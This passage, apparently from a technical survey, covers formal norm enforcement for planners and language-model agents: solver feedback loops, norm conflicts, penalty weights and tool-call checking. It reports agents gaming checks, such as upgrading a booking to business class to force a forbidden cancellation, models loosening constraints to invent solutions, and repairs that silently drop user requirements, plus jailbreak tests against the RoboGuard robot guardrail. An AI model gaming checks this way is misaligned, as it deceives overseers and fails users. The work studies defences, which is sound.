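Once breaches carry penalties, a planner can choose to commit one. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a system for situations such as rescues, where an important goal may justify breaking a rule. The system's policies have strict rules, defeasible rules and priorities, and each obligation or prohibition can carry penalty points. Without using a language model, the system translates the policy into an answer set program and uses a solver to find the best plan.

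In their main example, a self-driving car crosses a small town. Speeding adds one to three penalty points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit, and entering a closed road adds three. In non-emergency mode, the planner minimizes penalties first and travel time second. In emergency mode, it does the reverse. For one journey, the non-emergency plan took 67 units of time and incurred no penalty. The emergency plan took 30 units, but the car incurred 15 points by entering a closed road and exceeding the limit on every stretch.

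In an emergency, time takes priority over penalties, so no penalty can outweigh a faster route. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a hard constraint that forbids breaking the rules on pedestrians and stopped school buses. In another emergency, the car stops for pedestrians, but only after driving towards them at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. This happens because the hard constraint covers stopping at the crossing, while speeding still only incurs penalty points.

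Most of these searches took only seconds. In a town with 14 locations, the traffic problems took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds each with six possible speeds, and three harder problems with eleven speeds took 12.6 to 18.6 seconds.

For the airline desk, penalties are better suited to preferences than to R1. If breaking R1 only carried a penalty, an agent with a strong incentive to please customers could accept the penalty and cancel a 26-hour-old booking.

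### A simulated robot under defeasible rules

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured the effects of constraining a planner with defeasible deontic logic. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite side. The rules forbid the centre cell, but a green sign gives a permission that overrides the prohibition. If the arm breaches the prohibition, a "failing that" chain requires it to move the cube out of the centre.

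The planner, which is not a language model, samples possible pushes, and a learned model of the environment predicts where each would leave the cube. The software then discards pushes that it predicts would break a rule. Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the agent 400 times, on 50 variations of each of eight tasks.

The agent with the rules kept the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times the rate of the same agent without them. It completed the task in 66.2% of runs, while the agent without rules almost always completed it. Much of this drop in completion comes from the test's design, in which a breach can turn the sign red and a red sign stops the robot from moving.

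The exception worked as intended. When the cube was outside the centre, the agent moved it in on 7.4% of decisions while the rules forbade this and on 53.5% while a green sign permitted it. The repair duty also had a clear effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a rule partway through each run and reset the sign, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre. This left the cube there without permission in 152 of the 400 runs. The robot had moved it out by the next step in 114 of those, which it would have had no reason to do under a rule that only forbade entering the centre.

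Most of the remaining breaches came from wrong facts. The predicted position of the cube was off by 3.1 cm on average, nearly a quarter of a cell's width. When the software used the true positions from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. Without the true positions, adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7% and also increased task completion.

Wrong facts also triggered duties that didn't apply. The rules required the agent to move the cube out of the centre 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre. This error is like reinstating a booking that was correctly cancelled. A compliance rate doesn't capture it, because an unnecessary repair breaks no rule.

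The result also depends on what "in the centre cell" means. The phrase could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of the cube, either along the whole path or only where the cube comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading, compliance with this rule ranged from 65.5% under the strictest to 97.8% under the most lenient. R1 is similarly ambiguous, since its 24 hours could start when the customer submits the booking or when the payment clears.

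Another version of the agent could break rules but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the strictest reading, it completed the task in 95.8% of runs but kept the cube out of the centre in only 44.8%, compared with 65.5% for the agent that discarded illegal pushes. The logic added little delay, since each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds while planning took 12.5 seconds per action.

### Logic programs for language-model agents

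Few systems combine a language-model agent with a logic program of norms, and those that do mostly use the program to allow or block individual calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose policies are written in Datalog, a simpler relative of answer set programming. The rules can trace how information reached a call through several agents and tools, for example to stop untrusted data from reaching an outside recipient. According to *NOMOS*, a language model translates the written policy into Datalog, and people review the result. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses answer set programming to check agents' interactions with tools. It cautions that a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input can still contain the wrong policy.

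AgenticRei, a prototype that Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, comes closest to what R1 and R4 require. It combines permissions, prohibitions, obligations, waivers and explicit priorities, and its logic engine runs outside the language model. In one example, the rules forbid a payments agent from making large transfers, but a treasury officer's approval overrides the prohibition. An approved transfer then creates a duty to file a report within 15 days, unless the recipient is in an exempt category. Each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds.

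The software adds the duty to the tool's result, where the language model can read it, and records a deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, the software alerts someone, but it can't make the agent act. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the system on examples but don't measure how often agents fulfil their duties. The system's duties arise from permitted actions, such as an approved transfer, rather than from breaches. The system blocks any action the policy doesn't permit, so it has no rule for a wrongful cancellation that has already gone through.

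Without such rules, another language model would have to notice which duties the agent still has, and current models do this poorly. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) tested existing models on records of agents' actions. When duties remained, guard models (language models built to check for unsafe behaviour) recognized this in at most 29.17% of cases. One guard model, Llama Guard 3, never reported a remaining duty. Training on synthetic examples improved results. For one model, it raised the share of reported duties that were correct from 51.49% to 82.98%.

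## Returning the solver's findings to the model so that it can replan

Solvers, model checkers and logic programs can reject a plan, but they don't write a better one. The language model has to do that, using whatever the software passes on from the checker. The procedure is a loop:

```
report = none
repeat up to N times:
    plan    = model's draft, given the request, the norms,
              the previous plan and the report
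    verdict = checker's result for the plan
    if the plan passed: carry it out and stop
    report  = the checker's findings, put into words
use the fallback
```

Only the plan should change between attempts, because a model that can also edit the norms can pass the check by weakening them. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for trucks, drones and robot arms in which a language model writes both the plan and the formulas, and may revise either when they contradict each other. This makes sense when the mission exists only in prose, but an airline would not want its agent to resolve a conflict with R1 by changing the rule.

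### What to report

Checkers differ in what they can report about a rejected plan or call:

| Feedback | Airline example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "Rejected" | Any checker |
| Rule broken | R2 | A checker that tests each norm separately |
| Unsatisfiable core | R1, age 26, no airline cancellation, the call | An SMT solver |
| Counterexample | Look up, compute age (20 hours), cancel | A model checker or solver |
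| First faulty step | The cancellation | A simulator or model checker |
| Permitted alternative | Check for flown legs | A checker that also tests other actions |

Suppose the model submits the earlier plan that cancels recent bookings without checking for flown legs. The software could return very little:

```
Plan rejected. Revise it and submit it again.
```

Or it could combine several kinds of feedback:

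```
Plan rejected: it can break R2.
R2:              before cancelling, check that the customer
                 has not flown any leg of the trip.
Failing run:     LOOKUP, AGE (20 hours), DECIDE, CANCEL
First fault:     CANCEL calls cancel(id) with no earlier
                 check_flown(id).
Permitted here:  check_flown(id)
Still required:  cancel the booking if R1 and R2 allow it.
```

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback while keeping the model, prompt and verifier the same. The model answered questions about which actions a machine had to take, and Z3 searched for counterexamples to its answers. Final accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 58.5% with a generic rejection. It rose to 80.0% when the feedback named the violated requirements, and to 98.5% when it also included Z3's counterexample.

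Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested feedback that lists permitted alternatives in 50 small text-adventure games. Two small models each had up to four attempts per game. With the game's own error message, which gave only the position of the invalid command, the better model won 14 games. Repeating the rejected command alongside its position raised this to 18. Adding a list of up to 12 permitted commands raised it to 35 when the feedback was in prose and 36 when it was in a structured format, so the format made little difference. On a subset of 15 games with the game's own error message, allowing eight attempts instead of four won no extra games for either model.

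Part of that gain may come from hints. In the example Ray and Goyal give, the list of permitted commands included the one that won the game. An airline checker could build a similar list by testing each tool call against the trace so far, but many permitted calls would not help the customer.

Unsatisfiable cores help in a different way. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, had language models translate problems such as staff rosters into answer set programs. If a program has no solution, either the model mistranslated the problem or the problem really is impossible, and the solver's bare message doesn't distinguish the two. With only that message, the weaker of two models kept editing its constraints until it had "solved" 79% of the impossible problems. With a minimal core, the figure fell to 7%. The test had only 14 impossible problems, and the stronger model invented no solutions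 with either kind of feedback. (A core can also reveal a conflict that no redraft will fix, which the next section covers.)

Dai and colleagues' experiments are closer to agent planning. GPT-5 reached a correct result in 87.9% of runs when the software gave detailed diagnostics, compared with 63.6% when it reported only that an error had occurred.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

A repair prompt contains the old plan and the solver's report, so it uses more tokens than a request for a new plan. A fair comparison gives both approaches the same token budget, and the benefit of feedback then looks smaller.

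In *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), models that can read images attempted spatial puzzles, and some received pictures of where their plan had failed. First revisions made with these pictures fixed the fault shown in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts, but 132 of those 175 revisions then failed somewhere else. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and picture feedback solved 39.1%, a difference too small to be reliable. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) also found no advantage for repair in formal theorem proving. For one of its two models, a repair attempt used about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

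These results fit the earlier ones if feedback helps mainly when it tells the model something new. A text-adventure player can't know which commands the game accepts. An airline agent already has the policy in its prompt, so naming R2 adds less, though a failing run can still show the model a branch it overlooked.

Soteria's records suggest that the structure of the plan matters as well. He and colleagues give the planner the verifier's error message together with advice for that type of mistake. Their comparison of planning with and without sub-plans, described earlier, also shows how much the retries helped:

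| | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Planning turns | 68 | 60 |
| Verified on the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Verified within eight retries | 65 (95.6%) | 38 (63.3%) |

Retries fixed 32 of the 35 plans that initially failed when the model used sub-plans, but only 24 of 46 when it didn't. Norm violations in the single large plans persisted across retries because fixing them required a redesign. With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax or type errors, which are easier to patch. If a plan keeps violating the same norm, writing a new one is probably better than patching it again.

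### Learning from earlier rejections

The software can also use past failures to improve the model's first draft of a plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) does this with "localized corrections". On a set of training problems, a language model writes a plan step by step, and a simulator finds the first illegal move. The software then adds a one-line correction to the prompt, for example that the only legal moves from cell (3,4) are north and south.

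The experiment used an 8 by 8 grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. After 60 training problems, 89% of the model's plans were valid, meaning they never left the grid or crossed a wall. The best baseline, a majority vote over five answers, reached 59%. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. The model needed no verifier during the test, while a baseline that consulted one reached 55%.

Kumar and Cohen correct the first error because an illegal move leaves the agent's position undefined, which makes later moves mostly meaningless. In a separate maze test with another model, correcting the first error led to success in 57% of problems, correcting every error in 56%, and correcting only the last in 46%. When the researchers corrupted half of the corrections, the share of valid plans fell from 57% to 36%. Valid plans can also miss the goal. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 46% of plans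 were valid but only 20% solved the puzzle.

*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also improves the prompt, but it starts from a score. A model checker tests each robot plan against a set of rules, and the loss is the share of rules that the plan violates. A language model then criticizes the prompt and rewrites it to lower the loss. On test tasks, plans from the rewritten prompts satisfied 86% of the rules on average, while a method that retrains the model reached 98%.

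The loss is useful for comparing prompts but unsuitable for deciding whether to accept a plan. It weights every rule equally, so skipping a confirmation would count as much as wrongly cancelling a booking. It also has no term for reaching the goal. One of the driving rules is G (Pedestrian → F (Action = Stop)), which means that whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it stops at that moment or later. A robot that never moves satisfies this rule, and so does one that drives past the pedestrian and stops at the next corner.

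### When to stop

The system of Winston and colleagues hands control back to the user after three failed retries. After eight failed retries, Soteria proceeds with the plan that passed the most checks. It warns the agent about the norms it couldn't prove the plan satisfies, and the runtime monitor tests every call.

The retry budget affects how many tasks the agent completes. With eight retries, Soteria completed 60% of the airline tasks using GPT-5.4-mini. With three, it averaged 50.8% over five runs. The comparison is rough because the 60% comes from a single run. The agent breached no formalized norm at either setting.

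A loop can also stop before it uses up its budget. The loop in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) ends when the model's output stops changing or the checker has no usable feedback left. With either condition, an airline customer would not have to wait while the model produces eight nearly identical drafts.

Some of these choices can let a violation through:

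- **Handing over to the user.** The blocked call never runs, but earlier calls may have left duties open. If the agent has cancelled one booking and gets stuck on a second before confirming the first, stopping there breaks R3.
- **Running a partly verified plan with a monitor.** The monitor can block a cancellation that lacks a flown-legs check. It can't prevent a missing confirmation, because it tests duties such as R3 only at the end. The airline formulas contain no such duties, so those tests couldn't expose this weakness.
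- **Running a partly verified plan without a monitor.** The agent can break any norm that the verifier failed to prove. Soteria's strict mode, which doesn't use the monitor, therefore accepts only fully verified plans.
- **Extracting the facts again at each attempt.** In the system of Winston and colleagues, each retry gives the language model that extracts the facts another chance to misread the booking time, and one misreading can be enough to let the call through.

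### Repairs that drop part of the request

A repaired plan can satisfy every formula and still fail the user. In the main example from Dai and colleagues, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel and stay at least one metre apart. Their direct routes cross, and both would reach the crossing at the same time. The planning tool reports the violated distance rule and the two movements involved.

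In the successful repair, the model changes the routes. Its first detour is too long for the 20-second deadline, but after a second report it finds two routes that keep the trucks about seven metres apart while both are driving. In other cases, the model makes the trucks drive one after the other. These plans are safe and the tool accepts them, but the user had asked for the trucks to move in parallel. That requirement was part of the plan's structure, which the model was free to revise, and none of the formulas the tool tested included it.

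The loop can't recover the lost requirement by itself. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the same problem for models that write programs for solvers. If a program omits a constraint but still runs successfully, the solver's output contains no sign of the omission. At the airline desk, the shortest repair for a breach of R2 is to delete the cancellation. The revised plan then passes, even though a customer with a valid claim gets nothing.

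One remedy is to write the request as a formula before the first draft and keep it fixed. For the airline customer, the formula could require that if the booking is at most 24 hours old and no leg has been flown, the plan ends with the booking cancelled and confirmed. The verifier would then reject the plan that deletes the cancellation. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) instead uses a program that infers the goal from the plan's actions and compares it with the real one. This could catch a deleted cancellation, but probably not the problem with the trucks, which reach the same destinations either way.

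### Whether retries favour loopholes

Each retry gives the model another chance to pass the check by exploiting a gap in the rules. Suppose 30% of drafts are good and pass, 2% pass through such an exploit, and the checker rejects the rest. With a single draft, 2% of tasks end with an exploit. With up to nine independent drafts, about 6% do, while 91% end with a good plan. Good plans outnumber exploits by 15 to 1 in both cases, so retrying increases the number of exploits but not their share of accepted plans.

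That changes when the rules forbid what the customer wants. If the model keeps drafting cancellations of a 26-hour-old booking and never drafts a refusal, the only drafts that can pass are exploits. If each draft has a 2% chance of passing this way, the chance that at least one of nine gets through is about 17%.

Feedback can make this better or worse, because the drafts are no longer independent. Under the real airline policy, the core for an uninsured economy passenger with a 26-hour-old booking lists the facts that prevent cancellation. The agent can change the cabin, though not the booking's age. He and colleagues recorded an agent that upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, although the run got full marks on the benchmark. Their eligibility formula, as listed, would accept the cancellation if the agent looked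 up the booking again after the upgrade. This agent had no checker and received no feedback, so the case is evidence of a gap in the rules, but not evidence that retries lead agents to it.

To find out whether a loop rewards a model for exploiting loopholes, researchers need tests whose results the model doesn't see. Ray and Goyal ran a small version with 15 programming tasks, showing the model the result of one test per task and hiding the rest. One model's first answers all passed the visible tests, but one answer failed a hidden test, and the model got no feedback that could have led it to fix the error. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), models saw every case that their specification got wrong, revised it, and were tested on the same 28 cases again. A model could pass by memorizing the answers, so the researchers searched the revised code for hard-coded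 cases and found none. They also audited whether the repairs generalized.

Dai and colleagues checked accepted results against the original mission, using scripts and manual inspection. Of 140 runs with GPT-5, the planning tool accepted 128, and 123 of those did what the mission asked. The other five, about 4% of the accepted results, were failures that the loop counted as successes. The figures aren't broken down by number of attempts, so they don't show whether later repairs were worse. A more direct test would compare plans accepted on the first attempt with those accepted after several rejections, on tasks of similar difficulty.

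## What to do when no plan satisfies every norm

Replanning helps only if a compliant plan exists. The software can check this by treating the actions as unknowns and using a solver to check whether any trace up to a certain length satisfies the norms, the facts and the user's request together. If the result is `unsat`, no plan within that limit will pass. The result doesn't show why, and the right response depends on the cause.

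Suppose the airline desk adds a norm:

- **R5.** If a customer reports a duplicate booking, cancel the duplicate before the conversation ends.

Four different problems can now produce `unsat`:

- A customer wants to cancel an ordinary 26-hour-old booking. R1 forbids this, so the agent can't fulfil the request lawfully.
- A customer reports a duplicate that is 26 hours old, and the airline is still operating the flight. R5 requires the cancellation and R1 forbids it, although they would agree about a 3-hour-old duplicate.
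- Someone adds a norm telling agents to leave reported duplicates to the billing team. This contradicts R5 for every reported duplicate, whatever its age.
- The developer writes R1 with a limit of 24, but the booking tool returns ages in minutes. A 20-hour-old booking has an age of 1,200, so the formula forbids a cancellation that the policy allows.

### Queries that separate the causes

The software can narrow down the cause by dropping some of the formulas and asking again. It first drops the request, then the facts of the case:

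| Cause | Norms, facts and request | Norms and facts | Norms and a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful request | `unsat` | `sat` | `sat` |
| Conflict in this situation | `unsat` | `unsat` | `sat` |
| Norms that always conflict | `unsat` | `unsat` | `unsat` |
| Wrong formula | `unsat` | Either | Either |

The last query has to keep the trigger, here the customer's report of a duplicate. Otherwise the solver can satisfy even contradictory norms with a conversation in which nobody reports a duplicate.

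The middle query can mislead when the agent's own action triggers the norms. If one norm required a confirmation after every cancellation and another forbade that confirmation, the agent could comply with both by never cancelling. The conflict between the norms would therefore look like an unlawful request until the software asserted that a cancellation takes place.

A developer cannot identify a wrong formula by querying the formulas alone. For example, the error with minutes gives the same three answers as an unlawful request. To expose it, the developer needs cases whose correct outcome is known, such as a 3-hour-old booking that staff would certainly cancel. Comparing two formalizations, as *MANTRA* does, can also help. However, *MANTRA* warns that checking only whether the two disagree is too coarse, because the solver may return a disagreement about unrelated tools.

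To find out which norms conflict, the software can remove them one at a time. For the 26-hour duplicate, it keeps the facts and drops the request. Removing R1 makes the remaining formulas satisfiable, so R1 is part of the conflict and the software puts it back. It then removes R2, R3 and R4 in turn and leaves them out, because the formulas stay unsatisfiable each time. Removing R5 makes the rest satisfiable, so the software puts R5 back. This leaves R1 and R5 as a minimal core, after one solver call per norm.

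A core can leave out other conflicts, so *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) also computes the minimal changes that would resolve all of them. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match clash, so the parent can drop either one. With several conflicts, the parent has to drop at least one goal from each. If A clashes with B and B clashes with C, the parent can drop either B alone or both A and C. The number of conflicts and of possible resolutions can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

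### A faulty formula or an impossible problem?

A core doesn't show whether one of its formulas is wrong. Sarkar's repair method, published in August 2026, has the language model decide. When the model's answer set program has no solution, the software extracts a minimal core by the same one-at-a-time removal. The repair prompt lists the constraints in the core and lets the model either correct or remove a constraint that misstates the problem, or leave the program unchanged if the problem is impossible. The model has up to three repair attempts.

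In one example, the model had to write a roster for six workers over five days. The core contained the staffing requirement for the last day and the six workers' individual limits. The model found that it had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text, relaxed it, and got a valid roster. Another puzzle asked for four points, all connected to each other, to be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours matched, which is impossible. When told only that no solution existed, the weaker of two models loosened the colouring rule and returned a colouring with two matching neighbours. When given the core, it kept the rule and reported that the puzzle had no solution.

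Sarkar tested the method on 77 problems. The weaker model invented far fewer solutions with cores than with bare messages. However, it invented none when it answered directly without a solver, so the cores mostly corrected errors that the loop with bare messages had introduced. With the stronger model, the method answered 89.6% of problems correctly, compared with 88.3% for bare messages, a difference within the noise. Step-by-step reasoning without a solver reached 98.7%. The solver-based method did worse only on scheduling problems, which require constraints that count workers.

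In these puzzles, the model was correcting its own translation. At the airline desk, the model could use the same prompt to flag a suspicious formula, but a person should decide whether to change it. An unsatisfiable core, like other solver feedback, doesn't show that a constraint is missing.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

Developers can do much of this diagnosis before any customer arrives. The tool that Feng and colleagues built looks for permanent conflicts by asserting that a rule's trigger occurs and asking whether any trace satisfies the whole rule set. In one example, a care robot has these two rules:

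```
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
     then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

when OpenCurtainRequest
     then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

When a dressed patient asks for open curtains, one rule requires the robot to open them within 30 minutes, and another requires it to keep them closed for 40. The solver returns `unsat`, so whenever the first rule applies, the robot must break a rule.

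Conflicts that depend on the situation need a harder query, because the tool has to find a history after which every continuation breaks a rule. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must not open them for 30 minutes after a dressed patient's request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the ban ends at minute 35, leaving the robot 5 minutes to open them. If the request comes at minute 10 and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers all the remaining time. The tool looks for required time windows that prohibitions cover completely, so it misses conflicts that don't take this form.

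The tool also tests descriptions of specific behaviour against the rules. If a wanted behaviour is unsatisfiable together with the rules, they are too strict. If an unwanted behaviour is satisfiable together with them, they are too loose. Across nine systems with 233 rules, Feng and colleagues found:

| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Rules that can never apply without a conflict | 0 |
| Conflicts in particular situations | 20 |
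| Wanted behaviours that the rules block | 2 |
| Unwanted behaviours that the rules allow | 38 |

People had already reviewed the rules by hand, which probably explains the zero. The 20 conflicts they missed each involved two or three rules and arose only under narrow conditions. Analysing each system took less than a minute. The people who wrote the rules found the tool's explanations helpful, but they also co-wrote the paper.

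These checks matter more when a language model drafts the rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes an agent's rules, Z3 searches them for gaps and conflicts, and administrators approve the result. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that generates checking code and a proof that the code matches a formal specification. People still have to confirm that the specification matches the written policy and that its rules don't conflict.

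### Refusing, or asking someone

Refusing is the right response to an unlawful request because it satisfies every norm, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between norms. For example, an agent that leaves the 26-hour duplicate alone follows R1 but breaks R5.

Asking a person takes time, and that person needs the authority to change whatever is blocking the plan. The unsatisfiable core shows whom to ask. A customer can change the request, someone with access to the records can correct a fact, and only the policy's owner can waive a norm.

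*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for planning trips. GPT-4 translated travel requests into constraints for Z3. When a request was impossible, the model used the unsatisfiable constraints to suggest a change. In one case there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so it searched for cities with a flight and suggested one. Simulated users could accept, refuse or state a preference. Within 20 rounds, the system found a feasible trip in 81.6% of cases on a set of 39 impossible requests and in 91.7% on a set of 12.

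A version without the solver resolved about 25%, but it had only one round, so the comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution. A fairer comparison gave both versions ten rounds but withheld the solver's reasons from one. Withholding the reasons lowered the success rate on the larger set from 78.6% to 63.7%.

The travel planner could relax constraints freely because they were the user's own wishes, but changing facts needs more care. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a factory system in which a language model explains the solver's core and proposes changes to the description of what the machines can do. The user must approve every change. The system made concrete proposals in three of four impossible cases and reached a feasible plan in all five scenarios where conditions had changed.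 But if a user approves a capability that a machine doesn't have, the solver will return a plan that the factory can't carry out.

People may also need help asking useful questions. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, users often struggled to formulate any, so the researchers added a component that suggests questions.

### Ranking norms or keeping as many as possible

If nobody is available to ask, the agent needs a rule for choosing which norm to break. Exceptions written into the norms, as in the logic programs described earlier, settle conflicts that someone foresaw. A ranking of the norms also settles unforeseen conflicts.

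Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024), in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, separate hard constraints from soft ones, which they arrange in ordered levels. One example ranks three norms for drivers, from most to least important:

1. Do not overtake a car in a danger zone.
2. Overtake a car that appears obstructed.
3. Do not overtake.

A driver behind an obstructed car should overtake, because the second norm outranks the third. If the obstructed car is in a danger zone, the driver should stay behind, because the first norm takes priority. The drawback of a strict ranking is that the agent will commit any number of lesser breaches to avoid a single breach of a more important norm.

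Another approach is to keep as many norms as possible. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) presents a program that finds every maximal consistent set of norms, meaning a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other norm were added. Steen models a 2020 dispute in which Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on bond purchases. The model's nine norms have three maximal consistent sets. One leaves out a single norm and roughly represents the EU court's position, while the other two each leave out two norms.

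Choosing the largest set would therefore favour the EU court, but only because of how the modeller divided the law into norms. Splitting one clause into two can change which set is largest. Steen's program can instead use a ranking to choose between the sets, or derive only the obligations they all share. In the worst case, it has to check every subset of the norms, and the 24 airline formulas have about 16.8 million subsets.

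### Weighing violations

The weighted penalties described earlier are a compromise between strict ranking and counting. The agent adds up the weights of the norms that each plan would break and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose a customer reports the 26-hour duplicate at night, when no supervisor is available. Another norm, R6, requires the agent to settle every complaint about a charge before the conversation ends. The weights are 10 for R1, 6 for R5 and 3 for R6. Cancelling the duplicate breaks R1, while refusing breaks both R5 and R6.

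| Action | Penalty if R6 has weight 3 | Penalty if R6 has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the duplicate | **10** | **10** |
| Refuse | 6 + 3 = **9** | 6 + 5 = **11** |

With the original weights, the agent refuses. Raising the weight of the least important norm from 3 to 5 makes it cancel, even though R1 still has by far the highest weight. The other methods don't depend on the weights. The agent always refuses under a ranking with R1 at the top, and it always cancels when it keeps the largest consistent set of norms, because giving up R1 alone lets it satisfy the other two.

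*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) extends weighting to actions with uncertain results. Its agents follow as many important norms as they can while minimizing the penalty for violations, and they behaved reasonably in four vacuum-cleaning scenarios. Such tests can show that an agent minimizes the penalty correctly, but the weights must still come from another source.

### Who sets the weights, and what to exclude from trading

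The designer usually sets the norms' weights. *PROBE*, for example, gives each of the 20 flight-booking policies a severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. It uses these values in a game for auditing agents, so they don't allow an agent to break one policy for the sake of another. When weights do allow such trade-offs, raising R6's weight from 3 to 5 has the same effect in some cases as repealing R1. Whoever has the authority to amend R1 should therefore set the weights. The customer and the language model shouldn't, since the customer wants the cancellation and the norms are meant to constrain the model. Users can reasonably weight their own preferences, as in a travel plan.

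Some norms should be hard constraints with no weight. Even a very large weight doesn't give the same protection, because enough minor breaches can still outweigh it. The case for a hard constraint is strongest when a breach would cause irreversible harm, when the norm protects someone who has no say in the decision, or when the requester can create the conflict. At the airline desk, for example, a customer who knows about R5 could report any unwanted booking as a duplicate.

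Hard constraints can also conflict with each other, leaving the agent with no permitted choice. Before deployment, the developer should check that the constraints are jointly satisfiable in every foreseeable situation, and decide what the agent does if they aren't. Stopping and calling a person is a sensible default where stopping is safe, but a car on a motorway may not be able to stop safely.

RoboGuard, a safety system for robots controlled by language models, keeps its safety rules fixed and allows only the plan to change. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three rules: respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. A separate language model, which never sees the user's messages, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic formulas. For example, once the map shows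 a person, a formula may forbid driving to that person's location. RoboGuard then checks the proposed plan against the formulas.

The stated aim is to follow the proposed plan as closely as safety allows. If a user asked a robot to inspect two rooms and one was hazardous, the robot would ideally still inspect the other. However, the published algorithm returns the plan unchanged if the whole plan passes, and otherwise returns only the safety specification. It does not search for the safe plan closest to the original.

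The tests used prompts designed to make the robot behave harmfully. In simulation, the strongest prompts prepared by an attacker with no access to RoboGuard led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On a physical robot, the same kind of attack always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it. The robot completed all the safe tasks in both settings, but these tasks, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, didn't conflict with the safety rules. The results therefore don't measure how much of a partly unsafe plan RoboGuard preserves.

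The remaining failures came from missing or incorrect formulas, for instance when the language model had to recognize that a hammer can also be a weapon. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when that model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% when it didn't.

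## Choosing when to check: during generation, before execution or at each step

Software can check an agent's tool call while the language model is still writing it, check a whole plan before the first call runs, or check each finished call just before it runs. Dantas and colleagues list a fourth option, examining the trace after the task, which helps with audits but comes too late to prevent harm.

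Checking during generation builds on constrained decoding, which restricts what a language model can output as it generates text. Developers commonly use constrained decoding to force tool calls into a valid format. When used to check norms, the software also rejects calls that break a norm.

### What each moment can catch

Airline norms R1 and R2 depend only on current facts and earlier calls, so a check at any of the three moments can enforce them. R3 requires a confirmation call after the cancellation, so only a check of the whole plan can establish in advance that the call follows.

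| | During generation | Before execution | At each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | The trace and the call the model is writing | Every branch of the plan, but no results | The trace and a finished call |
| R1 (24-hour limit) | Rejects the cancellation | Rejects a plan that could cancel an ineligible booking | Blocks the cancellation |
| R2 (flown legs) | Rejects a cancellation with no earlier check | Rejects a plan with an unchecked path | Blocks a cancellation with no earlier check |
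| R3 (confirmation) | Finds the omission at the end | Rejects a plan with an unconfirmed path | Finds the omission at the end |
| How the agent recovers | The model rewrites the call | The model redrafts the plan before anything has run | The model chooses another call |
| Access to the model | Control over how it generates text | Its text only, but it must write a formal plan | Its tool calls only |
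| Main cost | Solver queries and discarded text | Drafting and verifying plans | Milliseconds if ordinary code does the check, plus retries |

Checking during generation and checking at each step give the same results on all three norms. In fact, Dantas and colleagues class Agent-C, the best-known system that checks during generation, as a runtime monitor.

Checking before execution covers the most future steps, but it needs a complete plan and can't account for facts that change later. For example, suppose a plan is verified using a booking's age at lookup, and the booking passes the 24-hour limit before the cancellation. The verified plan would still let the cancellation through, while a check against the database just before the call would block it.

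### Agent-C, step by step

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps a trace of the session. Each entry holds the tool's name, its inputs, its output and any relevant database facts from just before the call. To produce the next call, the system runs this loop:

```
repeat up to N times:
    the model writes a tool name
        (if it writes plain text instead, do the end-of-session check)
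    the model writes the arguments, redoing any of the wrong type
    the software reads the database facts that the norms need
    the solver looks for a continuation of the session in which
        the norms, the trace and this call are all true together
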